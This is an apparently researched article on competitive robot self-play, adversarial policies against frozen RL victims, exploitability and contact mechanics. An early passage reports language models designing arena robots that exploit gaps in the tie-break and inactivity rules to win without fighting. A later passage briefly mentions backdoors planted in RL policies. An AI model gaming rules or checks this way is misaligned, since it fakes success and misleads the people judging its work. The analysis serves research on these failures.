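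The height rule led to stranger designs. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex gave a robot called *Wedgewarden Atlas* a tungsten weight that it lifts when both robots are close to losing for inactivity. Claude Fable 5.1 used a mast that rises while the robot holds its position. Presumably the organisers needed some way to settle a double loss, but a robot's height in a standoff has nothing to do with how well it fights.

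The tie-break is also easy to exploit. Claude Fable 5.1 fitted another robot, *Janus Anvil*, with a swinging 320-kilogram weight "to win stalls, timers and tiebreaks". In an 800-kilogram robot, the heaviest the rules allow, lifting this weight by 2.5 centimetres raises the centre of mass by one centimetre. Moving it sideways by 1.25 metres would shift the centre of mass by half a metre, so in principle a robot could satisfy the inactivity rule without driving.

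### How common the rule-based designs were

Tiwary and colleagues sampled 630 designs and counted the powered mechanisms in the 509 that could be built. They found scoops or ploughs on 208 robots, flippers on 31, spinners or drums on 21, clamps on ten and movable weights on three. About two in five robots were therefore equipped for the obvious plan of getting under the opponent and shoving. Fewer than one in a hundred had a weight that could be used for the height rule.

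Tactics based on the timers may be more common, because they need only a few lines of code and no extra parts. The models gave some modes in their control programs names such as "holdout" and "activity_win". But the researchers write only that "several" programs chose their actions by comparing the timers, so the share is unclear.

It is also unclear how much these tactics helped. The ninth revision of *Janus Anvil* won 38 and lost 16 of its matches against the other designs from the same run, but it had a second ramp as well as the swinging weight, and its record does not show how much each contributed. Many designs never entered the tournament because they failed the qualifying test, which was three short rounds against a plastic slab with no motors. Of 216 sampled robots that could be built but failed this test, 125 drove off the platform by themselves and 60 lost for inactivity.

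Still, *ArtifactArena* shows that a gap in the rules is enough to produce an odd way of winning, even when no opponent is learning. Such gaps are easier to find there than in self-play, because the language models were given the one-centimetre rule in writing before they designed anything. A self-play policy, which learns only from rewards, would find the rule only if two robots happened to time out at the same step often enough for the taller one's wins to affect training.

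### Closing gaps in advance

The inactivity rule is one of many precautions in *ArtifactArena*, and most of the others guard against cheating. The checking program deletes any settings in a design that would alter gravity or collisions. It calculates each part's mass from its volume and material, so a model cannot declare a tungsten block to be light. A hinge motor adds one kilogram for every 100 newton-metres of torque. Motors can only push one part of the robot against another, which rules out a motor that pulls on the opponent or the world.

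The size limits apply at every step of a match as well as at the start, since a robot could otherwise pass inspection folded up and then spread across the platform. An early design by Claude Fable 5.1 broke the limits by accident and lost two of its three qualifying rounds because its lifting arm rose too far. A robot that makes the simulation break down loses at once. The control program cannot open files or reach the network, and a robot loses if its program tampers with software that both robots use.

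Without these checks, winning by any of these means would have counted as much as winning with a well-timed shove. The designers had to think of each check separately, and they left out some physical limits. For example, motors in the arena can run at any speed without losing force or overheating, so a model can design a robot around a motor that no workshop could build.

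## How a learning opponent uncovers and amplifies weaknesses

The robots in *ArtifactArena* exploited gaps in written rules, and their opponents did not learn. In self-play, a robot can also win by exploiting flaws in its opponent's policy.

### The opponent as part of the environment

For the learning algorithm, the opponent is simply part of the world in which the robot acts. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, write this out for an opponent with a frozen policy. Suppose T(s, a, b) gives the probabilities of what happens next when the learner makes movement a and the opponent makes movement b in situation s. The opponent's policy π chooses b, so the learner in effect faces

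T′(s, a) = T(s, a, b), with b drawn from π(s)

Training against an opponent whose behaviour is fixed is an ordinary one-player problem. If the opponent always leans forward when something touches it, the learner can rely on that just as it relies on friction.

The best response to an opponent is the policy that scores highest against it. Reinforcement learning moves towards this policy in small steps, and may stop at one that no small change would improve, even though a very different policy would win more often. In self-play the best response also keeps changing, because the opponent is learning too.

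### A trick that wins now and loses later

In an invented example, a rover competes against a quadruped. The rover can either push the quadruped or attack its legs. The quadruped can keep its legs close together, which makes it quick, or spread them, which makes it slow but hard to topple. The rover's score is its chance of winning minus its chance of losing, and the quadruped's score is the negative of that.

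| | Quadruped stands narrow | Quadruped stands wide |
|---|---|---|
| Rover pushes | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Rover attacks the legs | +0.6 | −0.6 |

Suppose the quadruped always stands narrow and the rover attacks the legs in 2 percent of matches, more or less by accident. The rover's average result is 0.98 × (−0.2) + 0.02 × 0.6 = −0.184. A leg attack scores 0.784 above that average, so training makes it more frequent.

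As long as the rover attacks the legs in fewer than a quarter of matches, a wide stance hurts the quadruped more against pushing than it helps against leg attacks. The share of leg attacks can therefore grow from 2 to 25 percent before the quadruped would benefit from changing its stance.

If the two sides take turns learning a full best response to each other, the rover first switches to leg attacks and wins 80 percent of matches. The quadruped then spreads its legs, and the rover's win rate drops to 20 percent. The rover goes back to pushing, which wins 60 percent of matches against a slow opponent. The quadruped closes its legs again and cuts this to 40 percent. Each turn improves the results of the side that takes it, but after four turns both sides are back to their original strategies.

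Learning simultaneously in small steps does not help. If x is the share of leg attacks and y the share of wide stances, the rover's average result is

−0.2 + 0.4·y + x·(0.8 − 1.6·y)

The rover gains by raising x whenever y is below 1/2, and the quadruped gains by raising y whenever x is above 1/4. The two shares circle around the game's Nash equilibrium, x = 1/4 and y = 1/2. With steps of a fixed size, they drift away from it.

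The quadruped may also fail to adapt at all. A wide stance requires coordinated changes in many joints, and if the first few changes only make the robot slower, training may never reach the rest. The leg attack would then keep winning throughout training. *DiffFP* (2025), which proposes a training method for continuous control, lists both problems: persistent cycles in games like rock-paper-scissors, and learning that stalls even in games without such cycles.

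Simulated drones showed a similar pattern in *AgilePE* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which trained a pursuer to keep an evader in its field of view and the evader to escape, with each always facing the other's latest policy. By the end of training, the pursuers in two runs kept their current opponents in view 91 and 79 percent of the time, up from 16 percent at the start. But against the evader saved after 10,000 updates, their rates fell from 73 and 71 percent at that point to 54 and 43 percent at the end. The evaders also got worse against a simple scripted pursuer, which kept them in view about 10 percent of the time before self-play, 4 percent early on and 12 percent at the end.

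These figures are clearer evidence of forgetting than of cycling, because the pursuers did best against that evader while they were practising against it. Training against past opponents, the usual remedy, did not help here. Tang and colleagues compared plain self-play with two schemes that draw on past opponents, and plain self-play had the best average results for both roles after the same amount of training. However, they ran each scheme only twice, and the result conflicts with what Bansal and colleagues found with sumo robots.

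### Tactics in four simulated contests

Bansal and colleagues simulated three contests besides sumo. In Run to Goal, two robots face each other and each has to get past the other to a goal on the far side. You Shall Not Pass has the same layout, but one robot only has to block. The blocker receives +1000 if it stops the runner and is still standing at the end, and 0 if it stops the runner but has fallen. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout in which a successful defender gets a bonus of 500 points for touching the ball and another 500 for staying on its feet. The researchers found that these bonuses made the defending look more realistic.

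As in sumo, the shaping reward faded out early in training, and most of the tactics that emerged were not specifically rewarded. Blocking humanoids raised a hand to stop the runner, and runners learned to duck. Sumo humanoids took up a stable fighting stance and knocked opponents over with their heads. In another sumo run, one robot learned to charge and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. Kickers moved quickly left and right near the ball to fool the defender. Ants in Run to Goal used their legs to topple each other, a tactic similar to that of the later rovers that attack legs. Different random starts often led to somewhat different behaviour.

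Many of these tactics depend on what the opponent has learned. Stepping aside at the edge works against a robot that charges, but gains nothing against one that waits in the middle. A poor tactic can also survive because the opponent is weak. Some kickers that kept their shaping reward throughout training learned to carry the ball to the goal instead of kicking it, and defenders whose shaping reward was phased out beat them easily.

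After very long training, the policies became too specialised, which OpenAI describes as being precisely tailored to counter specific opponents. They did well against the kind of opponent they had trained with but badly against others, such as robots from a training run with a different random start. Win rates also oscillated during training as each side adjusted to the other's changes.

Besides using past versions as opponents, the researchers tried training three policies together, each facing current and past versions of all three. This produced clearly better humanoids than training one policy alone, but made little difference for ants, perhaps because ants from different runs behave similarly.

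Self-play also taught general skills. Bansal and colleagues exposed a robot trained in sumo to simulated wind, with no opponent present. It stayed up for an average of 372 of a possible 500 steps in the weakest wind, compared with 179 for a robot trained only to walk. The difference was small in the strongest wind, at 123 steps against 95. A policy can therefore balance well and still have a weakness that only certain opponents expose.

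### Attacks on frozen policies

Gleave and colleagues looked for such weaknesses by freezing the policies that Bansal and colleagues had released and training an adversarial policy against each one. An adversarial policy is trained only to make one fixed opponent, the victim, fail. The victims had trained for 680 to 1,360 million time steps, while each attacker trained for 20 million, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The attacker received a positive reward for winning and a negative one for losing or drawing, and it had no access to the victim's network. All the contests took place in simulation.

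In You Shall Not Pass, an ordinary blocker stopped the runner in 47 percent of races. The adversarial blocker stopped it in 86 percent without ever standing up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner toppled over without being touched. Lying down was not enough by itself, since a limp blocker and one that moved at random each won less than 1 percent of the time. The rules also helped the adversarial blocker, because Gleave and colleagues counted every race that the runner failed to finish as a win for the blocker, whereas Bansal and colleagues gave a fallen blocker 0 points instead of 1000.

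To find out why the runner fell, the researchers "masked" it. They replaced the part of its input that gives the opponent's position with a fixed value, a typical starting position, so that it could no longer observe what the blocker was doing. The table gives the share of races that the blocker won:

| Blocker | Normal runner | Masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | about 1% |

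Without this information, the runner did worse against an ordinary blocker, but the adversarial blocker lost almost all of its advantage. The adversarial blocker had been winning because its odd pose produced inputs that led the runner's network to choose bad movements. Consistent with this explanation, it caused patterns of activity inside the network that were even less typical of normal play than those caused by a randomly moving opponent.

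The results also form a cycle like the one in the rover example. The attacker beats the normal runner, which beats the ordinary blocker slightly more than half the time. The ordinary blocker beats the masked runner, which beats the attacker. Anyone who has watched people race or wrestle would expect a better player to beat a worse one fairly reliably, and self-play works best when that is true.

In humanoid sumo, a robot that falls loses, so the attackers could not lie down and instead knelt in a stable position in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 percent of matches while trying to tackle the kneeling robot. The attackers won only 62 and 45 percent of matches against two other victims, less than ordinary opponents did. Gleave and colleagues had also changed a rule here, so that a robot that fell before its opponent touched it lost the match instead of drawing.

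The method worked poorly in ant sumo. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the attacker controlling fewer values in the victim's input through its own joints, 15 for an ant compared with 24 for a humanoid. With fewer values, the attacker has fewer combinations that could mislead the victim. But an ant also stands on four legs and is much harder to topple, so misleading input may only make it step clumsily where a humanoid would fall. Because the two bodies differ in both respects, comparing them can't show which difference explains the result.

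An obvious defence is to keep training the victim against its attacker. In You Shall Not Pass, this cut the attacker's win rate from 87 percent to around 10 percent, but the runner lost its ability to deal with an ordinary blocker. A runner trained against both opponents did better, though the ordinary blocker still beat it 57 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent before retraining. Gleave and colleagues then trained new attackers against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the first attacker had. Like the first attacker, they lay on the ground, but they also physically tripped the runner.

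The second round is closer to what the rovers did. An opponent can make a runner fall through the runner's own inputs or by knocking its legs away, and extra training removed the first weakness but not the second. Masking the rover from the quadruped's observations could show which weakness the rovers exploit. The attack works by force if the quadruped still falls just as often, but if it falls less often, part of the attack's success comes from the quadruped's own reaction.

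### Newer attacks and defences

Later researchers have tried to improve the attacker's reward. The simplest choice is the negative of the victim's reward. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that, against a cooperating team, an attacker trained with this reward gets almost only bad results at first and may fail to learn.

In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the attacker's reward. It proposes several versions, the program briefly trains an attacker with each, and a second language model picks the most effective version as the starting point for the next round. For simulated humanoid sumo, the first model's rewards included penalties for tilting and bonuses for destabilising the opponent. The rovers learned to destabilise quadrupeds without any such bonus.

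Jiang and colleagues' method also estimates when the victim is most vulnerable, meaning when replacing its normal movement with a random one would do the most damage. At those moments, the attacker gets a larger reward for causing a large change in the victim's movements with only a slight change to the victim's inputs. They report higher success rates than earlier attacks achieved, which suggests that an attacker rewarded only for winning misses some weaknesses.

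An attacker can also plant a weakness, or "backdoor", in the victim. *PolicyGuard* (2026) tests a defence on the contests of Bansal and colleagues, against backdoors that make the victim behave badly when the opponent makes a particular movement.

Training a robot against an attacker can make it more robust, but only if the attacker stays dangerous. According to *Keep on Going* (2025), which trains humanoid motion policies this way, an attacker may stop improving if its reward is just the negative of the victim's. The victim then learns to resist little more than one weak attacker. The paper proposes giving the attacker a separate reward for causing safety failures, so that the contest is no longer zero-sum.

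### Exploitability

A frozen policy's worst possible opponent provides a measure of how weak it is. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, define the exploitability of a policy π in a zero-sum game as

exploitability(π) = V − min J(π, π′)

J(π, π′) is the average result of π against an opponent π′, and the minimum is over all possible opponents. V is the value of the game, the best average result that a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. An exploitability of 0 means that no opponent can reduce the policy's average result below V.

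In the rover example V is 0, and the three policies below compare as follows:

| Rover's policy | Result against a narrow stance | Worst result | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always push | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Always attack the legs | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Attack the legs in one match out of four | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the researchers tested these rovers only against a quadruped with a narrow stance, the rover that always attacks the legs would score far higher than the others, even though it is the easiest to exploit. Tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle policies that take advantage of one opponent's flaws, which *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) gives as a reason for measuring exploitability.

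If a rover starts winning more often against one fixed quadruped, it may have learned to steer and push better, which would help against almost any opponent, or it may only have discovered that this quadruped falls when something touches its left front leg. Peterson and colleagues' test against the initial policies cannot show which explanation is correct.

A low score against a fixed opponent doesn't prove that a player is weak either. To calculate how much an equilibrium player can give up by not adapting to a weak opponent, *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) subtracts the value of the game from the best response's result. Against the narrow stance, the difference is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6. The rover that attacks legs in a quarter of its matches is safe against every quadruped, but it misses easy wins against one that uses the narrow stance.

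Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly for some games with a limited number of positions and moves. A robot's joints can move in too many ways for that, so researchers train an attacker and measure how well it does. Since a better attacker might exist, the result is only a lower bound on exploitability. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which deals with games among very large numbers of players, tightens the bound by training three attackers with different methods and starting points and using the best result.

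In You Shall Not Pass, replacing the ordinary blocker with the adversarial one raised the blocker's result from 0.47 − 0.53 = −0.06 to 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72. This gives a lower bound of 0.78 on what the blocker's side could gain by switching policies, so the runner and its rival were still far from a Nash equilibrium after hundreds of millions of steps of self-play.

### Cross-play and newly trained attackers

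Cross-play between policies from separate training runs or methods exposes tactics that work only on a robot's usual partners. It takes little extra work because the policies already exist.

In *RoboStriker*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) used cross-play to compare nine ways of training humanoid boxers, with about 82,000 simulated bouts for each pairing. A policy trained only against an opponent that stood still could hit a passive target well, but lost 95 percent of its bouts against the full RoboStriker system. RoboStriker also beat a policy trained only against its opponent's latest version in 76 percent of bouts, and one that drew on past opponents in 69 percent. Yin and colleagues attribute the weaker results of the policy trained only against the latest version to cycling and forgetting. That policy spent 58 percent of the time facing its opponent at striking distance, compared with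 82 percent for RoboStriker.

Their results also include a reversal that testing against a single opponent could not have revealed. Against each of the four strongest policies, a policy trained against a fixed opponent did better than one that specialised in hitting still targets. But it won only 45 percent of its direct bouts with that specialist.

RoboStriker came first in that comparison, but when Liu and colleagues matched it with a new opponent, their own boxing system X-Box, it lost 97.6 percent of 16,384 simulated bouts. Some of these used robot bodies that RoboStriker does not support, so the fairest test is the 1,024 bouts in which both systems controlled the G1 humanoid. X-Box won all of them, 96 percent because RoboStriker fell, 4 percent because it left the ring, and none on points.

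X-Box was much less dominant against an opponent that combined Liu and colleagues' low-level controller, which keeps the robot balanced, with the kind of strategy training that RoboStriker uses. With both sides using a G1, this opponent won 54 percent of bouts, nearly all of them on points. X-Box's perfect record against RoboStriker therefore reflects RoboStriker's poor balance more than X-Box's boxing skill. Liu and colleagues similarly attribute the result to RoboStriker's policy having to keep the robot upright and fight at the same time. Their physical bouts did not include RoboStriker, so the weakness has shown up only in simulation.

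Cross-play reveals a weakness only if one of the available opponents exploits it. RoboStriker looked strong until the comparison included a system that made it fall. Wu and colleagues measured exploitability in simulation by picking the strongest opponent from an existing set of policies, none of which was trained specifically to attack the policy being tested. Their figures are therefore lower bounds too, and an attacker trained against that policy might well have raised them.

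Newly trained attackers can find weaknesses that nobody has encountered. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test on a two-player game in which researchers froze one player's policy and trained an attacker against it until the attacker stopped improving. The attackers won 90 to 96 percent of matches. Some of the frozen policies came from league training, which uses a varied population of opponents to prevent this sort of failure, but the attackers beat those policies about 94 percent of the time.

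An attack that beats a frozen policy might not last in self-play, where the victim can respond. Training a new quadruped against a frozen rover policy that attacks legs would test this. If the quadruped soon found a counter, the leg attack was probably temporary or specific to one training run. If it found none, the attack might be a sound way to fight quadrupeds, or the training might have failed to find a counter that exists. The poor results in ant sumo are similarly ambiguous, because they could mean that the ants had few weaknesses or that 20 million steps were too few to find them.

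## How the body decides which strategy works

Whether the leg attack is a sound tactic or only beats badly trained quadrupeds depends partly on mechanics. Peterson and colleagues did not calculate the forces needed to topple an ANYmal or drag a Leatherback, but the robots' published dimensions allow a rough estimate.

### Toppling a quadruped

A steady sideways push tips a standing robot over when

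F·h > m·g·b

F is the force of the push, h is the height at which it acts, m is the robot's mass, and g is gravitational acceleration (9.81 m/s²). The distance b is measured horizontally from the robot's centre of mass to the edge of the area between its feet, on the side away from the push. A robot is therefore easier to topple when the push is high or its stance is narrow.

The 50-kilogram ANYmal C is 52 centimetres wide when standing, according to the datasheet in *Botany Meets Robotics in Alpine Scree Monitoring* (2025), a study that used the robot to monitor plants on mountain slopes. With the centre of mass in the middle, b is at most 0.26 metres. Suppose a rover then knocks a leg inwards and cuts b to 0.05 metres. The force needed to tip the quadruped falls to a fifth:

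| Height of the push | b = 0.26 m | b = 0.05 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 255 N | 49 N |
| 0.2 m | 638 N | 123 N |

For comparison, 49 newtons is the weight of a 5-kilogram bag.

The feet may slide before the robot tips. With a friction coefficient of 0.8, a plausible value for rubber on a hard floor, friction can hold a 50-kilogram robot against at most 0.8 × 50 × 9.81 = 392 newtons. A push 20 centimetres above the floor would therefore slide a firmly standing ANYmal sideways before it reached the 638 newtons needed to tip the robot.

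The tops of the Leatherback rover's wheels are about 20 centimetres above the floor, based on NVIDIA's figure for their radius. The underside of a standing ANYmal C is about 47 centimetres up, according to measurements in *GenLoco* (2022), a paper on controllers that work for many four-legged robots. A rover of ordinary proportions can therefore reach little except the legs, and it cannot topple the quadruped by pushing at that height without first reducing b.

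Moving one leg takes much less force than moving the whole robot. A rover can't push harder than its wheels grip. If wheels and feet have the same friction coefficient, the rover has to weigh as much as the quadruped to slide all four feet, but only a quarter as much to slide one foot that carries a quarter of the weight. The leg's motors also resist, so the rover has to be heavier than that. But a walking quadruped keeps lifting its feet, and a foot in the air has no grip.

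Losing a foot can be worse than the table suggests. If four feet form a rectangle with the centre of mass above its middle, removing one leaves a triangle whose longest side runs beneath the centre of mass. Then b is 0, and the slightest push towards the missing foot tips the robot unless it shifts its weight or takes a step.

For a short blow, such as a rover driving into a leg, energy matters as well as force, because the centre of mass has to rise slightly before the robot goes over. If the centre of mass is at height H, the energy needed is

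m·g·(√(H² + b²) − H)

With H at half a metre, this comes to 31 joules when b is 0.26 metres and 1.2 joules when b is 0.05 metres. NVIDIA's catalogue does not list the Leatherback's mass, but a 20-kilogram rover would have this much kinetic energy at 1.8 and 0.35 metres per second respectively. A collision that a quadruped would easily withstand in a wide stance could knock it over in a narrow one.

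These formulas treat the quadruped as a rigid object, whereas a trained ANYmal can catch itself with a quick step. They explain why a rover would target the legs of almost any quadruped, but not how often it should succeed.

After toppling the quadruped, the rover still has to push it over the line. If the quadruped's body grips the floor as well as its feet did, this again takes 392 newtons, which a lighter rover cannot supply by steady pushing. If the body's friction coefficient were only 0.3, 147 newtons would be enough, and a 20-kilogram rover could just manage that. The value of the leg attack may therefore depend on the friction that the simulator assigns to the ANYmal's body, unless the quadruped staggers out of the ring by itself.

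### Dragging a rover

When a quadruped hooks a rover and pulls upwards as well as sideways, it transfers some of the rover's weight to its own feet. Suppose the quadruped weighs A, the rover weighs B, and the upward pull is U, all in newtons. With a friction coefficient μ for both, the greatest horizontal force that each can get from the floor is

quadruped: μ·(A + U)

rover: μ·(B − U)

The quadruped gains as much grip as the rover loses, because the floor still carries their combined weight.

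With a friction coefficient of 0.8 again, an ANYmal can pull a 20-kilogram rover with up to 392 newtons without lifting it, and the rover can resist with up to 157. If the ANYmal takes half the rover's weight, 98 newtons, its maximum pull rises to 471 newtons and the rover's maximum resistance falls to 78, so the ANYmal's advantage grows from 2.5:1 to 6:1. If the lift also raises the rover's driven wheels off the floor, the rover cannot drive away at all.

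An upward pull of 98 newtons seems possible. *Scientific Exploration of Challenging Planetary Analog Environments* (2023), which tested a team of ANYmals on terrain resembling that of other planets, gives the robot a payload capacity of 15 kilograms, or 147 newtons. Lifting with an outstretched leg is harder than carrying a load on the back, though, because the rover's weight tends to tip the quadruped forwards. If the leg hooks the rover 0.3 metres beyond the edge of the quadruped's support and 0.2 metres above the floor, the turning effect is

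98 × 0.3 + 78 × 0.2 = 45 newton-metres

To balance this, the quadruped has to keep its centre of mass at least 9 centimetres behind that edge, so it must learn to lean back on three legs while it pulls.

*GenLoco* lists the robot's thigh and calf at 30 centimetres each, so from a hip half a metre up, the foot can reach the top of a wheel about half a metre away. That reach might also be enough to swing a rover over the line from inside the ring.

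The quadruped could tip the rover over instead. The Leatherback's wheels are only 24 centimetres apart (b = 0.12 metres), so a sideways push near the top of the wheels would tip it before it slid. But tipping the rover would leave it in the ring, whereas dragging takes it to the line.

A rover can similarly gain grip by driving under one of the quadruped's feet, so that part of the quadruped's weight rests on the rover. The scoops and ploughs that language models designed for *ArtifactArena* use the same principle.

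### Ants, bugs and spiders

Experiments with other simulated bodies give some idea of how much the body affects who wins. *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues, 2017) introduced RoboSumo, a one-on-one contest in MuJoCo in which each robot is a four-legged ant, a six-legged bug or an eight-legged spider. A robot wins by pushing its opponent out of the ring or making the opponent's body touch the ground.

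The researchers first gave all three robots a mass of 10 and trained each body by self-play for the same number of rounds. They then matched the bodies against each other and made the weaker ones heavier until the contests were about even. The table gives the win rate of the first robot in each pair:

| Match | All masses 10 | Ant 13, bug 10, spider 39 |
|---|---|---|
| Ant against bug | 25% | 51% |
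| Ant against spider | 84% | 52% |
| Bug against spider | 90% | 52% |

At equal mass, the bug was the strongest and the spider by far the weakest, although eight legs should provide a broad base that is hard to tip. The spider needed almost four times the bug's mass to compete. That fits the mechanics, because the force needed to tip or slide a robot is proportional to its mass.

The results do not separate a body's physical strength from the difficulty of learning to use it. The spider's policy has to choose 16 motor commands at every step, compared with 12 for the bug and 8 for the ant, so the spider may have been less skilled after the same amount of training. Extra weight may have compensated for clumsy fighting as well as for a poor shape.

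The balance the researchers achieved also depended on the opponents and the training. In one later test, robots with the adjusted masses kept training as they fought three opponents that improved from round to round. With a standard learning method, spiders won an average of 45 percent of their matches, bugs 30 percent and ants 24 percent. But when the researchers rated 105 policies by their results in 1,000 contests between randomly chosen pairs, the five highest-rated were all for bugs and ants.

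Sensing may also shape tactics. A RoboSumo robot receives the position of its opponent's body but can detect the opponent's limbs only through contact forces, so it can't aim at a particular leg from a distance. The ants of Bansal and colleagues, which learned to topple each other with their legs, did receive the opponent's joint angles. A rover that couldn't sense where a quadruped's legs were might bump into them by accident but would have difficulty learning to attack them deliberately.

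### Bodies that change during training

*CompetEvo* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used the same three animals but let their bodies develop along with their behaviour, as Sims had done. One neural network sets the proportions of the robot's legs before each simulated match, and another controls the robot during it. Training adjusts both networks according to the rewards. The number of legs stays fixed, but each leg has five adjustable measurements: its distance from the torso, and the length and thickness of its upper and lower parts. That makes 20 measurements for the ant, 30 for the bug and 40 for the spider.

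The animals competed in sumo and in Run to Goal, where each robot tries to get past the other. Huang and colleagues ran 100 rounds for each pairing. In both contests, each animal's evolved version beat the original much more often than a second copy of the original did. The evolved versions also did better than the originals in most pairings with other species. Evolved spiders were still weak in sumo. The researchers attribute this to the spiders' thin legs and the difficulty of coordinating so many of them.

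The evolved bodies differed between the two contests. In Run to Goal, the limbs facing the direction of travel became sturdier, while many thighs became thinner, apparently to save energy. In sumo, where an attack can come from any side, most lower legs thickened. Some spiders grew two or three long legs that formed a stable triangle with the shorter ones. They also spread their legs to resist a charge, which increases b.

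The evolved bug developed a tactic much like the rovers' leg attack. It grew three very strong legs, clamped them onto one of its opponent's legs and overturned the opponent. Clamping a leg lets the attacker apply force upwards as well as sideways, and prevents the opponent from stepping to regain its balance.

Huang and colleagues report one pairing, in Run to Goal, in which the evolved bug lost to an ordinary ant. The ant was small enough to crawl underneath the bug, lift it off the ground and carry it to the goal, so the bug's bigger, stronger legs were no use. This is the extreme case of dragging, in which U equals the opponent's whole weight and the opponent has no grip left.

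It is less clear how much of the evolved bodies' success came from their shape. In *CompetEvo*, a thicker limb automatically gets more motor power and presumably weighs more. The RoboSumo results show that mass alone can turn a body that nearly always loses into an equal competitor. A fair test of shape would compare original and evolved bodies with the same total mass and motor power, but Huang and colleagues do not report one.

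Designers can also use training to prevent a tactic that a body makes possible. Without preliminary training, spiders in Run to Goal learned to jump over their opponents and avoid the fight. The researchers did not want this, so they first trained the animals for about 100 rounds to move forward close to the ground.

### Soft robots with a fixed rhythm

In all these contests, the robots' policies changed along with the results, which makes it hard to measure the effect of the body alone. Anne, Syrkis and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites*, largely avoided this problem in a wrestling contest between soft robots, because the robots have no learned control. Each is a flat figure on a five-by-five grid of cells. A cell can be empty, rigid, soft, or one of four kinds of muscle that stretch and shrink horizontally or vertically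 in a fixed rhythm. The robots have no sensors and cannot react to an opponent, so a robot's arrangement of cells determines how it moves.

Two robots start at opposite ends of a simulated arena 30 cells wide. A robot's score is the share of 200 time steps during which it is closer to the centre than its opponent. It can score well by arriving quickly, pushing the other robot away or holding its ground. The two sides evolve in turn, with new bodies on one side competing against 50 fixed opponents from the other. Each mutation adds, removes or changes a robot's cells.

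Anne and colleagues ran this procedure three times and compared it with a version that evolved bodies against a fixed set of random opponents. They entered the ten best bodies per side from every run in a tournament and calculated Elo ratings, which measure playing strength from wins and losses. The bodies that evolved against evolving opponents were significantly stronger.

They were also faster, which is the researchers' explanation. The score is relative, so a robot that already reaches the centre before a slow opponent gains no further reward by moving faster. If its opponents become faster, it has to keep up.

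Several quite different bodies could compete in the study, which does not single out one shape as the winner. For one run, Anne and colleagues sorted the bodies on each side into five groups of similar shapes and followed their ratings over ten generations. All the groups were present from the first generation, and most became stronger on average, although one had disappeared from one side by the end. Speed seems to have mattered more than any one design, perhaps because the score rewarded arriving early as much as wrestling well.

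### Whether different bodies are enough to create roles

Peterson and colleagues claim that different bodies are enough to produce a division of labour, which goes further than saying that the body affects who wins. Part of the claim is true by construction, because robots with different bodies will behave somewhat differently whatever they learn. It would be more informative to know whether a robot leaves a task it can do to a teammate because the teammate does it better.

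The two tactics may not involve teamwork. Attacking the legs could be a rover's best way of fighting a quadruped, and dragging could be a quadruped's best way of fighting a rover. In that case, the same tactics should appear when one rover trains against one quadruped. Tactics that appeared only in teams, or that a robot changed when its teammate was missing, would be better evidence of a division of labour.

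A comparison with teams of identical robots is the obvious check, but averaging each robot's behaviour over training runs can hide roles in those teams. Suppose one of two identical quadrupeds does most of the attacking while the other stays back, but chance decides in each run which one attacks. Averaged over many runs, both attack equally often and there seem to be no roles. Researchers would have to measure the size of the difference between teammates within each run before averaging across runs.

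If this difference were just as large in mixed teams and the rover always did the same job, the bodies would determine which robot does which job but would not be the reason the team divides the work.

Swapping bodies is harder, because a policy for a rover's wheels cannot control a quadruped's joints. Researchers could instead swap everything else, such as the starting positions and the amount of preliminary training, and see whether the tactics stay with the bodies. The animals in *CompetEvo* would allow a more direct swap, because the evolved and original versions of a species have the same joints. Huang and colleagues do not report testing whether the evolved bug's policy still clamps its opponent's leg when it controls the original, weaker body. If it did, the tactic would depend less on the new legs than it appears to.

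Any of these comparisons would need many training runs, because behaviour can vary with the random start even when the bodies are the same. Bansal and colleagues' ants also toppled opponents with bodies identical to their own, so bringing down an opponent with the legs does not require a difference in bodies.

None of the other studies fills this gap. Al-Shedivat et al. and Huang et al. matched robots with the same body and robots with different bodies, but only one-on-one, and they compared win rates instead of counting tactics. Anne et al. removed learned control from the comparison, but their robots also had no teammates.

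*Learning cooperative behaviours in adversarial multi-agent systems* (Wang, Das and Millard, 2023) extended RoboSumo so that a simulated ant and bug fight as a team against a spider. Despite their names, all three robots have four legs and are the same size. They differ only in the maximum force they can apply, which is 0.20 newtons for the ant, 0.18 for the bug and 0.22 for the spider. The ant and the spider had already been trained, and the bug learned while they fought each other. Counting a win as +1, a loss as −1 and a timeout as 0, the team averaged between 0.15 and 0.47 over a long test, so even the weakest robot learned to contribute.

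Wang and colleagues measured how often and how quickly the team won, but not which robot did what. Their reward also encouraged the bug to attack, because it gave the bug credit for moving towards the spider and for driving it back. The teammates also differed in their training, as they did in the rover experiment. The available evidence suggests that bodies limit which tactics are possible and help determine which ones win. No one has tested whether a difference in bodies alone makes teammates specialise.

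## Flaws in simulated physics, and what carries over to real robots

The forces in the previous section came from ordinary mechanics, which a simulator only approximates. A rover that topples a quadruped in simulation may be using leverage that would also work in the real world, or it may be getting a push that no real rover could get. A tactic that depends on such a push is a simulator exploit, meaning it works only because the simulated physics is wrong or incomplete.

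### How simulated contact goes wrong

Researchers usually describe contact between solid bodies with three laws, which *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023) uses to compare simulators. The Signorini condition requires that bodies never overlap and that they push on each other only while they touch. Coulomb's law limits friction to the friction coefficient μ times the force pressing the surfaces together. The maximum dissipation principle requires friction to act in the direction that slows sliding the most. Forces that satisfy all three laws are hard to calculate, so simulators trade some realism for speed or stability. *From Compliant to Rigid Contact Simulation* (2024) cites tests against real-world data in which current simulators fail to reproduce contact accurately.

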